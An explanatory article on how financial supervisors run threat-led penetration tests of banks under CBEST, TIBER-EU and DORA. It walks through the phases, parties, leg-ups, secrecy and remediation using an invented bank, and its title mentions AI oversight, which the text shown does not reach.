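# Threat-led penetration testing of banks under CBEST and TIBER-EU, and its use as a model for AI oversight

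## What a threat-led test is and why supervisors began to require it

Financial supervisors are the public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and the payment and clearing systems that connect them. They need to know whether a large bank would withstand a skilled attacker trying to break into its computers. In Britain since 2014, and across the European Union more recently, they have tried to find out through threat-led tests, in which outside specialists attack the bank. The specialists work in secret, on the systems the bank uses every day, and copy the methods of attackers who might plausibly target that bank. Regulators usually call this "threat-led penetration testing", or TLPT.

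In June 2013 the Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank of England that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, called for a programme to "improve and test resilience to cyber attack" (Bank of England, *Record of Financial Policy Committee Meeting held on 18 June 2013*, 2013). The British authorities began with a questionnaire, which was cheaper than a threat-led test. They sent it to thirty-six firms: the largest British banks and foreign banks active in London, plus the main payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges. In his speech *Cyber resilience* (2015), Andrew Gracie, then an executive director of the Bank, reported that the answers showed no immediate critical shortcomings but some room for improvement.

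Gracie (2014), in *Managing cyber risk*, told a bankers' conference that a questionnaire is ultimately a self-assessment that the authorities still needed to compare with reality. In the 2015 speech, Gracie called audits and the sampling of controls insufficient, partly because internal auditors struggle to keep up with changes in this field. Supervisors also could not rely on banks' plans for fires, floods and bombs. Those plans depended on a second site, at a safe distance, with a copy of the data. But the two sites run the same software and mirror each other, so an attacker who destroys data at one may destroy it at both.

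Banks were already paying for penetration tests, in which specialists look for ways into a particular system. Ian Glover, then president of CREST, the industry body that examines such specialists, argued in a 2014 statement printed by Vigilance Security Magazine that these tests gave good assurance against traditional attacks but did not address more sophisticated ones. CREST had an interest, because it had helped to develop the accreditation standards for the new threat-led tests. Supervisors have since come to similar views. In *Varying shades of red*, a 2019 survey of the schemes for the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong report that one authority used threat-led tests to find problems that its assessments of firms' cyber maturity had missed. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator, still rated threat-led tests the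 most effective means of finding unknown weaknesses, according to a summary in Mondaq's *Cyber resilience in financial services*.

All of these judgements come from bodies that run the schemes or approve the testers, but the basic argument doesn't rely on them. Whether a bank's staff would notice an intruder depends on how they behave on an ordinary working day, which no document can establish.

### How it differs from other tests

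Under the definition that the G7 governments agreed in 2018, which Kleijmeer and colleagues adopt, a threat-led test is a controlled attempt to compromise an organisation's cyber resilience by imitating the tactics of real attackers. It is based on intelligence about who would target that organisation. It covers people and procedures as well as technology, and as few people as possible know about it beforehand.

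EU law also requires the test to cover several or all of the firm's critical functions, meaning services whose failure could harm customers, the firm or the financial system. The British equivalent is "important business services". Before the attack, the parties agree on targets, called flags, inside the systems that support those functions, and a red team that reaches a flag has shown that a real attacker could do the same.

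The same paper sets the threat-led test beside the ordinary penetration test, drawing on guidance from the Saudi central bank and the Association of Banks in Singapore. These are the main differences:

| | Threat-led test | Ordinary penetration test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Find weaknesses in protection, detection and response | Find weaknesses in particular systems |
| Scope | The whole firm: people, processes and technology | A limited technical assessment |
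| Who sets the scope | The few insiders who manage the test | The defenders |
| What the defenders know | Nothing beforehand | They take part from the start |
| Controls under test | Protection, detection and response | Protection |
| After the break-in | Testers push on towards critical assets and functions | Testers do very little more |
| Live systems | Yes | Usually only limited contact |
| Duration | Months | Weeks |

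The rows about the defenders matter most. In an ordinary penetration test, the defenders choose what the testers may attack and know when they are coming. The test can show that a system has a weakness, but not whether anyone would have noticed an attacker exploiting it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025), which sets the EU's detailed rules for threat-led tests, gives the same reason for secrecy: security staff who knew of a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome.

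A vulnerability scan is narrower than an ordinary or threat-led penetration test. Software checks systems against a list of known weaknesses and reports the matches, but nobody tries to break in. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) treats scans, source code reviews and ordinary penetration tests as routine. All but the smallest financial firms must run suitable tests of this kind at least once a year on every system that supports a critical function. Selected firms must also carry out threat-led tests.

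In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through what they would do in an imagined emergency. These exercises suit questions about recovery, such as how to restart payments after a total loss of data, which a threat-led test does little to answer. Kleijmeer and colleagues see the two as complementary, since managers can use what a red team achieves as a realistic scenario to discuss.

A cyber stress test also starts from an imagined disruption, but firms calculate its consequences. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes rounds in which firms modelled corrupted data in a retail payments scheme (2022) and disruption to wholesale services (2024). In April 2026 the Bank launched a third round, on the failure of a cloud provider. Firms take part voluntarily, and the Bank wants to learn how damage would spread through the financial system rather than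 how an attacker might have got in.

British supervisors have also kept the questionnaire. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, the current version has 50 multiple-choice questions, and supervisors may ask for evidence to support the answers.

A threat-led test can only imitate a real attack, because testers have a deadline and must stay within legal and ethical limits, while real attackers can wait for years and break the law. The European Commission therefore allows leg-ups, in which the firm gives a red team that gets stuck information or access so that it can try the later stages of the attack.

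### The parties

The supervisor orders or approves the test and follows it closely but does not carry it out. In the EU it appoints a test manager, an official who stays with one test from start to finish. Inside the firm, a control team of a few people manages the test and hides it from everyone else. This team is called the Control Group in the British scheme and the white team in older papers. The threat intelligence provider, an outside company, studies who might attack the firm and how, and writes the scenarios. The red team carries out the attack. The blue team, the firm's own defenders, does not know a test is under way. Kleijmeer and colleagues give a good reason for keeping the intelligence work separate from the attack. Left to itself, a red team may demonstrate what it does best, which is not necessarily what a real attacker would do.

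### From a voluntary scheme to a legal duty

The Bank of England launched CBEST, the first of these schemes, in May 2014. It runs the scheme with the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank's own arm for supervising banks and insurers. CREST described it as the first initiative of its type from any central bank. Firms could decline at first, but in July 2015 the Financial Policy Committee asked the authorities to ensure that core firms completed their tests and to make CBEST part of regular assessment (Gracie, 2015, *Cyber in context*).

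The Dutch central bank and the private sector started a scheme called TIBER-NL in 2016. Tested firms pay a third of the cost of managing the programme, and the central bank pays the rest. In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), which builds on the Dutch scheme and CBEST. Each country could decide whether to adopt it, and by November 2019 Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden had done so. The G7 principles of 2018 drew on the same two schemes, and authorities elsewhere used these schemes and principles as a blueprint.

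DORA then turned the practice into a legal duty in the EU. Legislators adopted it in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 26 required the EU's financial authorities to draft technical standards "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework", and the Commission adopted these standards in February 2025 as Regulation 2025/1190. Central banks meanwhile revised TIBER-EU to fit DORA. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) lists the changes, which include strict deadlines for the documents and compulsory purple teaming, in which the red and blue teams work together after the attack to try out alternative attacks and defences.

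A bank required to run a threat-led test must follow DORA and Regulation 2025/1190. TIBER-EU is detailed, non-binding guidance on how to meet those legal requirements, and if the two conflict, the law prevails. The ECB makes this distinction in its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the "significant" banks for which it is the responsible authority. (SSM stands for Single Supervisory Mechanism, the system through which the ECB and national authorities supervise banks.) The ECB issued the guide on 21 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

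A significant bank may still volunteer for a TIBER test with a national authority, but the ECB will not count that test towards the bank's legal duty or move the date of the compulsory one. After a compulsory test that met the requirements, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules, but not certifying that the bank is secure. Under DORA, the attestation is meant to let authorities in other member states recognise the test.

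### Which firms, and how often

Under DORA the selected firms must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, and the authority may shorten or lengthen the interval. Regulation 2025/1190 lists the firms that authorities must normally include:

- banks that count as systemically important, globally or nationally, and parts of such banks;
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years, and electronic money institutions that passed the same mark or had more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding;
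- central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers;
- electronic trading venues with the largest share of a national market or more than 5% of EU turnover in certain instruments;
- the largest insurers, by measures such as premiums, reserves and total assets.

An authority can excuse a listed firm whose importance or risk does not justify a test, and it can add firms of other kinds, such as crypto-asset companies. The European Commission keeps the group small because a red team working on live systems can crash them, or can damage or expose data. Kleijmeer and colleagues also describe the cost as particularly prohibitive for smaller firms.

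In Britain, the PRA and the FCA work from an agreed list of firms, which they revise regularly. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide to the scheme, gives three occasions for a test. The regulator may ask for one as part of its normal cycle of supervision, the firm may request one with the regulator's agreement, or the regulator may want one after an incident to check that repairs have worked. The Bank's *2025 CBEST Thematic* draws on only 13 assessments from that year, across banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure.

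### STAR-FS and schemes outside Europe

In 2024 the British authorities introduced a lighter scheme, STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack and Response for the Finance Sector), for firms whose failure would not threaten the whole system. Like CBEST, it uses CREST-approved testing companies, and it keeps the main stages of CBEST, but the firm runs the test itself. In CBEST the regulator gives guidance throughout, must approve every change to the Control Group and normally receives the documents unredacted. Under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide*, the regulator receives a summary and the remediation plan, the firm's dated list of repairs. A firm that disagrees with the findings may add caveats before the regulator sees the reports.

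A STAR-FS test can count as a supervisory assessment even if the firm initiates it. The firm must notify the regulator, let it comment on the scope, and hand over the remediation plan at the end. This takes less effort from both sides and reaches more firms, but it requires more trust in the firm. The authorities seem to recognise the risk, since they expect testers to tell CREST if they suspect that a firm has left vulnerable systems out of the scope, warned the people who run those systems, or pressed for a flattering report.

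Outside Europe, Canada's banking supervisor published a framework called Intelligence-led Cyber Resilience Testing in 2023. Kleijmeer and colleagues compared older schemes in Hong Kong (iCAST, from 2016), Singapore (AASE, 2018) and Saudi Arabia (FEER, 2019) with the European ones and found the same basic steps in all of them. The rules on testers varied more. In 2019, Saudi Arabia required accredited external testers, while Singapore, which had few specialists, let firms use their own staff.

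## How a test runs, from the supervisor's letter to the repairs

Wexcombe is an invented British bank, but its test follows the real CBEST rules. Its critical function is high-value payments, which are large, urgent transfers such as the money for a house purchase or a company takeover. If Wexcombe could not send them, or sent false ones, it would harm its customers within hours and other banks soon afterwards.

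The Bank of England's 2024 guide to CBEST divides a test into four phases and gives an indicative length for each: six weeks for initiation, ten for threat intelligence, fourteen for the attack and four for closure. These add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months, but the average project takes 9 to 12 months. The length depends largely on how quickly the firm can hire its two outside companies, whether those companies are available, and what the repairs involve. The Bank warns firms against treating the indicative lengths as a fixed plan, because a rigid timetable could limit what the test covers.

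### Initiation: about six weeks

The supervisor writes to Wexcombe to request a CBEST test and asks it to get in touch within 40 working days. Meanwhile, the supervisor starts drafting the scope document, which at this stage lists only the critical functions the supervisor wants to test, in this case high-value payments.

At a kick-off meeting, the supervisor explains the process and agrees with Wexcombe how the parties will exchange documents securely. Wexcombe then proposes its control team. A senior executive, the sponsor, is accountable for the whole test, and a co-ordinator runs it from day to day. The other members are experts on the systems being tested, usually one per system, or people who can make decisions about risk. If an outside supplier runs part of the payment system, someone from that supplier may also have to join.

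The supervisor also provides draft clauses for Wexcombe's contracts with the threat intelligence provider and the red team's company. The clauses require Wexcombe to give the supervisor, on request, copies of everything the two companies write, including drafts.

The control team now fills in the rest of the scope document. It lists the systems that high-value payments depend on and explains why it chose them. Suppose it names three: the system in which staff enter and approve payments, the gateway that sends payments to other banks, and the directory that controls who can log in to either. The supervisor and the control team then agree on the "compromise actions", the kinds of damage the red team should try to show it could do. These can concern confidentiality (reading data), integrity (changing it) or availability (stopping a service). For Wexcombe, they choose sending a false payment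 and halting all payments during a working day. The sponsor signs the finished document and the control team sends it to the supervisor.

At roughly the same time, the control team invites bids from accredited companies, interviews them and hires one for the intelligence work and one for the attack. The contracts protect the testers from prosecution. Breaking into someone else's computers is a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, so the red team's company must make sure it has permission to test the systems in scope. The test cannot continue until Wexcombe confirms to the supervisor that suitable contracts are in place. The control team also writes a project plan and a risk assessment, which normally stay inside the bank, although the supervisor can ask to see the plan.

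### Threat intelligence: about ten weeks

The control team sends the scope document to both companies so that the red team can begin planning early. It also gives the threat intelligence provider a description of how the bank is organised, a technical overview of each system, the bank's own assessment of the threats it faces, and details of recent incidents. This helps because the provider has only weeks to work, and facts about a bank's internal network are among the hardest to obtain legally.

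Testers call this a "grey box" approach. In a "black box" test, the outsiders would start with no information from the firm. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European counterpart of the CBEST guide, firms have gained more from their tests when they gave the outside companies more relevant information.

The provider writes two reports. One, the targeting report, describes Wexcombe as an attacker would see it from outside, including what the bank publishes about itself, what has leaked, and which people, procedures and systems look like weak points. The provider avoids direct contact with the bank's systems as far as possible while gathering this material, because the defenders might notice.

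The threat intelligence report covers the likely attackers, their motives and their abilities, and turns the most serious threats into scenarios. The scenarios are fictional but draw on real attacks, and the provider has to concentrate on what is probable rather than on everything that is theoretically possible. In the 2025 tests, according to the Bank of England, the most common simulated attackers were highly capable state actors, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most frequent scenarios involved a compromised supplier, the deception of staff, or an insider. Wexcombe's scenarios might therefore be these:

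- A criminal group gets in through a software supplier and tries to send false payments.
- Hackers working for a hostile state trick an employee into letting them in, and try to halt payments on a busy day.
- A clerk in the payments department, working with criminals, misuses legitimate access to approve a false payment.

The Bank of England expects the parties to every test to consider scenarios involving insiders and suppliers. These scenarios take longer to prepare, because the red team may need a realistic user account, a working device and the help of a real employee or supplier.

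Other attacks may be excluded from the test, such as physical attacks or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. If an attack would be destructive, the control team may let the red team reach the point where it could do the damage, provided it stops there. Wexcombe's second scenario has to work this way, because actually halting high-value payments would cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

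The provider sends first drafts of both reports to the control team, which passes them to the red team, and all three discuss them at a workshop. The provider then revises the reports, and the control team sends the new drafts to the supervisor at least a week before the "validation workshop", a three-hour meeting that the supervisor arranges. At this meeting, the provider presents its reports, the supervisor comments on them, and the red team presents a draft of its attack plan. The provider then gives the final reports to the control team, which forwards them to the supervisor and the red team. The red team now takes over from the provider. At Wexcombe, only the control team may see the reports until the test is over.

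### The golden thread

The Bank of England uses the phrase "golden thread" for the link between what the red team does and the reason for doing it. In the attack plan, the red team must show how each step relates to a scenario in the threat intelligence report and to a system in the scope document. The scope document in turn connects that system to a critical function. For Wexcombe's first scenario, the thread could look like this:

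| Link | Where it appears | Wexcombe's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical function | Scope document | High-value payments |
| System | Scope document | The system in which staff enter and approve payments |
| Compromise action | Scope document | Sending a false payment |
| Scenario | Threat intelligence report | Criminals enter through a software supplier in order to steal money |
| Flag | Attack plan | Reach a position from which the red team could approve a payment |
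| Attack step | Attack plan | Move from the supplier's connection into the payments department's network |
| Finding | Test report | The supplier could reach more of the network than its work required |
| Repair | Remediation plan | Restrict the supplier's access and check that of all other suppliers |

The thread keeps the red team from attacking whatever is easiest to break. If the red team finds a badly protected server in the marketing department, that server matters to the test only as a possible route to payments. The thread also helps the control team persuade senior managers to pay for repairs after the test, because the team can explain which service each repair protects and from which attackers.

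Scenarios can share steps. Both groups of outside attackers in Wexcombe's test have to get from an ordinary part of the network to the payment systems, so the red team can do this once and then go after the different flags from there.

One drawback is that the red team may discover a promising route that none of the scenarios covers. The CBEST test leaves such routes unexplored, but the Bank of England encourages firms to test them later.

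### The attack: about fourteen weeks

The red team first finishes the attack plan. For each step, the plan sets out what must be in place beforehand, which flag the red team is trying to capture, what would count as success, and what help the team might request if it gets stuck. The red team also writes a risk management plan. The control team approves both plans, and the supervisor receives copies.

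The attack has three broad stages. The red team gets into the bank's network, moves through it towards the target, and then acts on the target. In Wexcombe's first scenario, the team enters through the supplier's connection and gradually obtains the access rights of someone who works in payments, until it could approve a transfer. At that point it has captured the flag, so it records the evidence and goes no further.

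The red team normally updates the control team and the supervisor once a week. It tells them which flags it has and has not captured, what risks have come up, and where it may soon need help. The threat intelligence provider remains available and adds new information to its reports if the threat changes during the attack. If the red team has not completed every scenario when time runs out, the parties should consider an extension.

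The red team's company generally produces a draft test report within two weeks of the end of the attack. It gives the draft to the control team, which forwards it to the supervisor. The report contains one summary for the board and another for the bank's technical leaders, then describes the red team's progress through each scenario, its findings and its recommendations. Names, email addresses, server names and similar details must be removed before the supervisor receives the draft, because the supervisor does not need them for its analysis and a real attacker could use them.

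After the attack, the two outside companies assess the bank's staff. Asking about security earlier would have put people on their guard. The red team's company interviews the defenders and scores their ability to detect and respond to attacks. The department that follows threats for the bank scores itself, and the threat intelligence provider then examines its evidence and challenges the scores. Wexcombe cannot vet the results of either assessment before the supervisor receives them.

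The phase ends with a review workshop for the supervisor, the control team and the two companies. The red team explains how far it got in each scenario and what it thinks it could have achieved with more time and resources. If the control team believes the draft contains mistakes, it can raise them with the supervisor before or during the workshop. The red team's company then issues the final report, which again goes to the supervisor through the control team.

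### Closure: about four weeks, and then the repairs

After a CBEST test, which has no pass or fail grade, the control team drafts a remediation plan using the supervisor's template and sends it to the supervisor. The two meet to discuss the plan and agree on changes, and the control team then submits the final version.

The plan has to explain the business risks that the technical findings create. It also covers who will oversee the repairs, what the board and senior managers have contributed, and whether the same weaknesses might exist in parts of the bank that the test did not cover. At Wexcombe, restricting one supplier's access could take days, while checking every supplier's access could take months. The wider check may matter more, because the next attacker has no reason to choose the same supplier.

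The Bank of England's review of the 2025 tests recommends setting milestones by how much they reduce risk, not only by which technical tasks the firm has finished. It also recommends that firms check that their repairs work. By this standard, Wexcombe would need evidence, before closing the finding, that its new access rule stops an attacker who starts from the supplier's connection from reaching the payment systems.

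The two outside companies also meet the supervisor to discuss what went well and badly, and the supervisor records their suggestions. The formal project then ends, but the supervisor follows the repairs for another six to twelve months or longer, while the bank sends updates and confirms when each repair is complete. Finally, the supervisor combines the findings from all recent tests in a report for the rest of the industry, without naming the firms.

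### Why the test is secret and uses live systems

The test is secret so that the defenders behave as they would on an ordinary day. For a similar reason, the CBEST rules require tests on live systems unless there are legal or ethical obstacles. A copy of Wexcombe's payment system would not have the clerks who use it every day, the exceptions that managers have granted over the years, or the defenders who are supposed to be watching.

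The test is kept secret for most of a year, so the control team chooses a code name unrelated to the bank's real name, and the parties use it in all their messages and documents. This makes it harder for anyone who comes across a report by accident to tell whose weaknesses it describes. The control team stays as small as possible, and the ECB suggests that its members could sign non-disclosure agreements.

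The control team should also include people at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents. If Wexcombe's defenders notice the intruders and raise the alarm, the report will eventually reach someone who knows about the test. That person can let the defenders continue their work but stop the bank from calling the police or warning other banks about an attack that isn't real.

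### How the parties prevent harm

The European Commission requires firms to consider the harm that their own defenders might do, as well as the damage that a red team can do to live systems. For example, Wexcombe's defenders might believe that criminals had reached the payment gateway and shut it down. The bank would then be unable to pay anyone, even though the red team had broken nothing.

Before the attack, the ECB expects firms to check that they have back-ups and can restore the systems in scope. During the attack, the control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage to a system. In the EU, the European Commission forbids testers and threat intelligence providers to:

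- destroy equipment without authorisation;
- modify information or systems in an uncontrolled way;
- deliberately interrupt a critical function;
- bring in systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation;
- disclose the results without authorisation.

The ECB's list of activities that contracts should exclude also includes blackmail and threatening or bribing employees, all of which real criminals do. In Wexcombe's third scenario, the red team therefore cannot test whether a clerk would give in to pressure. The control team has to give the red team a clerk's access, and the red team can then test what a corrupt insider could do with it.

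After the attack, the red team has to remove the backdoors and malware it installed, disable its remote control of the bank's machines, and securely delete any passwords it collected. The ECB would prefer this clean-up to wait until the red and blue teams have gone through the attack together, which can be as much as ten weeks later. Waiting makes the joint work more realistic, but it leaves the red team's tools on live systems for longer. The bank has to weigh the added realism against the longer exposure, because under TIBER-EU it is ultimately responsible for the test and its risks. In Britain too, the control team remains in charge of the risks throughout.

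### When the red team is stuck

Suppose that in Wexcombe's second scenario the red team spends five weeks trying and failing to trick employees into letting it in. If it carried on until the time ran out, the bank would learn that its staff are hard to deceive, but not what would happen if one of them eventually made a mistake.

The attack plan provides for the possibility that the red team can't get in. It might specify that, after five weeks without a way in, the red team may ask for an ordinary employee's account and laptop. The control team and the red team agree on this help, called a leg-up, with the supervisor. The control team then supplies the account and laptop, and the red team continues from inside the network. The red team must record the leg-up in its report. Readers should then treat the two parts of the scenario separately. The bank's outer defences held for five weeks, and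 the later steps show what an attacker could do after getting past them.

Under EU rules, the control team may give a leg-up only if the red team has no reasonable alternative. The ECB adds that the control team should not hand over the flag itself or switch off security controls, because the red team would then show only that the control team can grant access to its own systems.

The control team also has to prepare leg-ups in advance. If someone at Wexcombe suddenly orders a laptop and a payments account for an employee nobody has met, the request may arouse suspicion. The ECB therefore asks control teams to be ready to provide leg-ups without causing alarm or delay.

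### When the blue team learns of the test

A defender can notice the red team without spoiling the test. If an analyst at Wexcombe sees a strange log-in, takes it for a real attack and starts to investigate, the test is working as intended, and the control team only needs to keep the alarm from spreading outside the bank. It becomes a problem if the analyst works out that the intruders are testers.

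In Britain, the control team must tell the supervisor immediately if it knows or suspects that the test is no longer secret. The CBEST guide does not set out what should happen next, so the parties have to decide case by case.

The EU rules go further. If any member of staff detects the testers' activities, the control team consults the red team and proposes a way to continue the test in secret, which the test manager must approve. One option is to tell the analyst about the test. The European Commission allows this if there are strong reasons and the test manager agrees beforehand, and gives the example of a defender who has detected the test. The analyst could promise to keep quiet, and the red team could move on to a scenario the analyst doesn't know about.

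The test will not work if the whole security department knows about it. As a last resort in exceptional circumstances, the EU rules permit a limited form of purple teaming during the attack phase, again with the authority's approval. The Commission describes three methods. In "catch-and-release", the defenders catch the red team, which then resumes its scenario. "War gaming" uses more complex scenarios to test strategic decisions. In a "collaborative proof-of-concept", the two sides try out particular security measures together.

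The time spent on this work counts towards the minimum length of the attack phase, so the firm does not have to start again. But the firm can no longer find out whether its defenders would have noticed the attack without a warning. The test manager may also refuse to recognise a test if someone has compromised its secrecy.

### When someone finds a dangerous flaw midway

In its third week of work, the threat intelligence provider might discover that anyone on the internet can reach one of Wexcombe's payment servers. The flaw would give the red team an excellent starting point, but real criminals could also use it, and they might find it before the attack phase begins.

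Under the CBEST rules, the provider must tell the control team about the flaw immediately, and the control team may repair it. The control team should then tell the supervisor and discuss the repair with the red team. In the attack phase, the red team can simulate the flaw by acting as though the server were still exposed. The red team therefore loses little from the repair, which removes most of the temptation to keep quiet about the flaw for the sake of a better test.

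If the red team finds the flaw during the attack, the repair needs more care, because an urgent change to a payment server could alert the defenders that something unusual is happening. Under TIBER-EU, the control team may begin repairs during the attack, using technical information from the red team and consulting the test manager closely, but it must disturb the test and its secrecy as little as possible. Wexcombe might, for instance, include the repair in its next routine maintenance if that was only a day or two away. If it was a month away, the bank would have to repair the flaw sooner and accept the greater risk to secrecy, because customers' money is at stake.

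The red team could also find traces of a real intruder. The ECB treats the discovery of an actual compromise as an exceptional circumstance in which the head of the control team may suspend the test after consulting the test manager. The defenders can then deal with the real attacker without having to work out which intruders are testers.

### What TIBER-EU and DORA do differently

If Wexcombe were a large bank in the EU, its test would go through much the same stages. The biggest differences are the timetable and what happens after the attack. The CBEST phases have indicative lengths, whereas the European Commission's Regulation 2025/1190 sets binding deadlines for most documents.

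| Step | CBEST | DORA and TIBER-EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Project outline and code name within 3 months of the authority's notification; scope document within 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | No fixed length; typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks for the attack alone |
| Red team's report | Draft generally within 2 weeks of the end of the attack | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
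| Blue team's report | Not required | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Replay and purple teaming | Not required | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Remediation plan | Part of the closure phase of about 4 weeks | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that the red and blue teams' reports are complete |

The two figures for the attack are not directly comparable, because CBEST's fourteen weeks also cover the final planning, the assessments of the bank's staff and the review workshop. The EU's minimum of twelve weeks covers only the attack, and the European Commission based it on experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests. A complex firm may need longer.

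An EU test can also take longer overall. The ECB's indicative times are four to six weeks for threat intelligence and two to three weeks for the attack plan. If a bank used all the time available for preparation and closure, the test would take about fifteen months even with the shortest permitted attack. That total excludes the authority's check of the red and blue teams' reports, which has no deadline.

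The EU rules are more specific about scenarios. They require at least three, which together must cover the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the bank's systems and data. Wexcombe's British test dealt with halted and false payments, so in the EU it would also need a scenario about the theft of information. One of the three may be built around a threat that nobody has yet seen but that experts expect, which the ECB calls "scenario-X". This lets the testers look ahead, while the limit of one keeps most of the test based on known attackers.

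### The blue team's report, the replay and purple teaming

In CBEST, the defenders contribute after the attack mainly by answering the red team company's questions for its assessment. They have a larger role in the EU. When the attack phase ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team that a test has taken place. The red team then gives its report to the control team, which passes it to the blue team and the test manager.

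The blue team uses it to write its own report. For each step of the attack, the blue team lists what it detected and the entries in the bank's records that prove the detection. It also comments on the red team's findings, gives its view of why the successful attacks worked, and suggests topics for purple teaming. The control team gives this report to the red team and the test manager.

The comparison can reveal things that neither side knew. Wexcombe's red team might believe that it moved from the supplier's connection to the payments department unseen, while the blue team's records show that a monitoring program raised an alert within minutes and an employee dismissed it as a false alarm. The bank would then have to change how its staff handle alerts, because buying another monitoring program would do little to fix that weakness.

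The two teams then hold a replay, going through the attack step by step and discussing what each side did. The red team explains how its actions worked, and the blue team can ask what would have stopped them.

In purple teaming, the two teams then go beyond what happened in the test. They choose topics together, based on the weaknesses they found and, where relevant, on anything the red team had no chance to try. They can talk through alternative attacks, try them on live systems, or return to a planned scenario that the red team could not finish. At Wexcombe, they might ask what would have happened if the employee had taken the alert seriously and cut off the supplier's connection. The red team could then show whether it had another route. Because everyone now knows about the exercise, purple teaming cannot test how alert the defenders are on an ordinary day. It is better suited to finding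 out which defences would work, and the defenders learn this directly from the people who attacked them.

Wexcombe would then write a summary of the test and a remediation plan. For every finding, the European Commission requires the plan to include the underlying cause, the proposed repair and its expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risks of not fixing the weakness. Where relevant, the plan must also cover the risks of the repair itself, which could be considerable if the bank has to change a system that sends payments all day.

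### Joint and pooled tests

Wexcombe might belong to a group whose banks all send payments through the same in-house technology company. In the EU, the authorities can arrange a joint test for firms in the same group that share systems or an in-house technology provider. They must prefer a joint test to separate ones if it could save money and effort without making the test less sound.

A pooled test is for financial firms that rely on the same outside provider, such as a cloud company. The firms need not belong to the same group. If Wexcombe and several competitors ran their payment gateways on one provider's computers and were tested separately, several red teams would attack that provider at different times, and each attack would carry a risk to all the provider's customers.

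In both kinds of test, the authorities choose a lead firm to conduct the test, and one authority leads the supervision. Authorities from other member states that have a stake in the test can observe it or appoint their own test managers. At least one scenario must include the shared provider's systems. Every firm keeps its own control team and assesses its own risks, and the lead firm's control team also assesses the risks of testing several firms together.

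The ECB recommends that all the firms use the same red team and threat intelligence provider, but it also advises limiting the number of participants. Each additional firm adds another control team that must know about the test, more documents to circulate and more people who must agree to any change.

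## How the supervisor keeps control of a test it does not carry out

Wexcombe hires the red team and can halt the test at any time, and no official touches the payment system during it. The Bank of England still calls CBEST a "regulator-led assessment", and whether that description fits depends on what control means. A supervisor can control a test by deciding that it happens, shaping what the testers do, judging the result, or compelling the bank to fix any weaknesses found. It can have one of these powers without the others. For instance, it could order a test but let the bank choose targets so easy that the results are worthless.

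The Bank of England and the ECB have each published a table that divides the steps of a test among the people involved. Both tables use four labels. By the usual convention, the responsible person does the work and the accountable person answers for it. The responsible person consults some of the others beforehand and merely informs the rest. The labels can mislead, because the accompanying rules sometimes give the supervisor more say than the table does. This comparison draws on both:

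| Step | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding that a bank must undergo a test | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Critical functions in scope | Supervisor names them | Bank proposes them, test manager approves |
| Choice of testers | Bank, after consulting the supervisor | Bank, unless the test manager objects |
| Threat intelligence report | Bank accepts it once it reflects the supervisor's comments | Bank and test manager both approve |
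| Attack plan | Bank accepts it and informs the supervisor | Bank and test manager both approve |
| Leg-ups | Bank, with the supervisor's agreement | Bank, with the test manager's approval |
| Red team's report | Bank accepts it, supervisor reviews it | Test manager checks that it is complete |
| Remediation plan | Supervisor accepts it | Supervisor approves it before issuing the attestation |

In the British table, the supervisor is accountable for only two steps: deciding that the bank will undergo a test, and sending the letter. The bank's sponsor is accountable for nearly everything else, including steps that the supervisor performs, such as accepting the remediation plan. The ECB likewise holds that the test manager is not accountable for running the test, for its outcome or for planning repairs.

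Supervisors therefore have a say in the attack but are not responsible if it crashes a payment system. This is sensible because, if Wexcombe could blame the supervisor for an accident, it would have less reason to prepare its back-ups and watch the red team closely. The drawback is that an official who presses for a bolder attack does not bear the consequences, so the bank's power to stop the test matters. The ECB's guide for significant banks narrows that power slightly, since the control team is to agree any pause with the test manager.

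### Who shapes the attack

In Britain, the supervisor names the critical functions before agreeing the rest of the scope with the bank. Under TIBER-EU, the bank draws up the list of functions and the test manager approves it. The ECB suggests that one test should usually cover no more than ten functions, and the bank must explain in writing why it has left any out.

These two procedures require different knowledge. The British supervisor has to know in advance which of Wexcombe's services matter to the financial system, which a supervisor should know anyway. A test manager has to notice if the bank has left out something awkward or given a weak reason for an omission.

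The tables differ again on the threat intelligence report. In the British one, the control team accepts the report and the supervisor is only informed. But the supervisor may ask for an extra workshop halfway through the intelligence work, when changing direction is still easy, and the Bank of England does not treat the report as final until the provider has incorporated the supervisor's feedback. The red team takes over only after the supervisor has agreed to the scenarios, so in practice Wexcombe could not proceed with scenarios that the supervisor had rejected. The test manager's written approval under TIBER-EU has much the same effect.

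The ECB also recommends that authorities produce or buy a report on the threats to their country's whole financial sector. The national intelligence agency may review the report, which is mainly a starting point for the threat intelligence providers. The test manager can also compare a provider's work with it. If the report described attacks through software suppliers as the main danger and Wexcombe's provider did not mention them, the test manager would have grounds to ask why.

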